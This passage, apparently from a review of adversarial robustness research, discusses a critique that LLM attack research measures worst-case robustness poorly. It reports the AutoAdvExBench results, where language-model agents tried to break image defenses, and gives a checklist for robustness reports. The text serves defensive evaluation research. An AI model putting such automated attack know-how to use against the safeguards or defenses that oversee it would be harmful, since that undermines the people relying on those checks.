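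Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They respond to the second that newer models are better in the average case but little better in the worst case. They would like scientific papers to study narrow, well-defined sub-problems, such as perturbing images within an ℓp budget, but accept that demonstrating a real danger can be valuable even outside such a sub-problem.

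The paper's case is strongest on measurement. If nobody can search systematically for the worst prompt, a failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for an image classifier. The paper's current title says that the field "is not making any progress", which goes further than the argument supports, because a lack of progress is also hard to establish when progress is hard to measure.

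### Handing the evaluation to an AI agent

Adaptive attacks are slow to develop because an expert has to read each defense and find its flaws. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this. An agent received the paper and code for an image defense and had to produce adversarial images that beat it. The attacks are easy to score by running the images through the defended model.

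The test had 51 implementations of defenses from research code and 24 from a self-study course, which had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defenses. The agent that did best on the research defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving the agents the published attack on a defense, where one existed, didn't help much, so understanding the weakness was probably not the main obstacle. The gap between the exercises and the research code suggests that much of the difficulty was in working with messy code.

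These results are from March 2025, and later models are much better at programming, so the results are a baseline and provide little evidence of what agents can do today. A successful attack in this test also doesn't settle whether the defense works, because some implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings.

The team building the benchmark found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code running for only 46. The other 165 failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions, so their results are hard to re-test.

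### What a robustness report has to state

A reader can't judge an attack from its name and a percentage. The details below are the ones that have changed published results.

- **Threat model.** State the norm, the budget and its scale, the goal, and what the attacker can see. Several CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, for instance, come from papers that used 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.
- **Loss.** Name it and say whether the attack was targeted. If it was, say how many classes it tried.
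- **Steps, step size and restarts.** Include any rule that changes the step during the attack. "PGD-20" leaves out most of this.
- **Queries.** Count forward and backward passes per input, including those spent on tuning, restarts and averaging over randomness.
- **Evidence of convergence.** Show that accuracy has stopped falling as the steps and restarts increase, and that it reaches zero when the budget is large enough.
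- **Results for each input.** Say which inputs survived each attack and, if possible, publish the adversarial examples. From the totals of 60 and 62 in the earlier example, the number surviving both could be anything from 22 to 60. With results per input, someone else can add a third attack and calculate a new bound without repeating the first two.

The report should also give the accuracy on unaltered inputs and the number of inputs tested. A demonstration by Croce and colleagues runs two of AutoAttack's four parts on 50 CIFAR-10 images and measures 52% accuracy under attack, while the same model has 59.53% under the full attack on all 10,000 images. The weaker attack gave the lower figure only because the sample was small. The report should also name the library and its version, and provide code and weights that others can still run.
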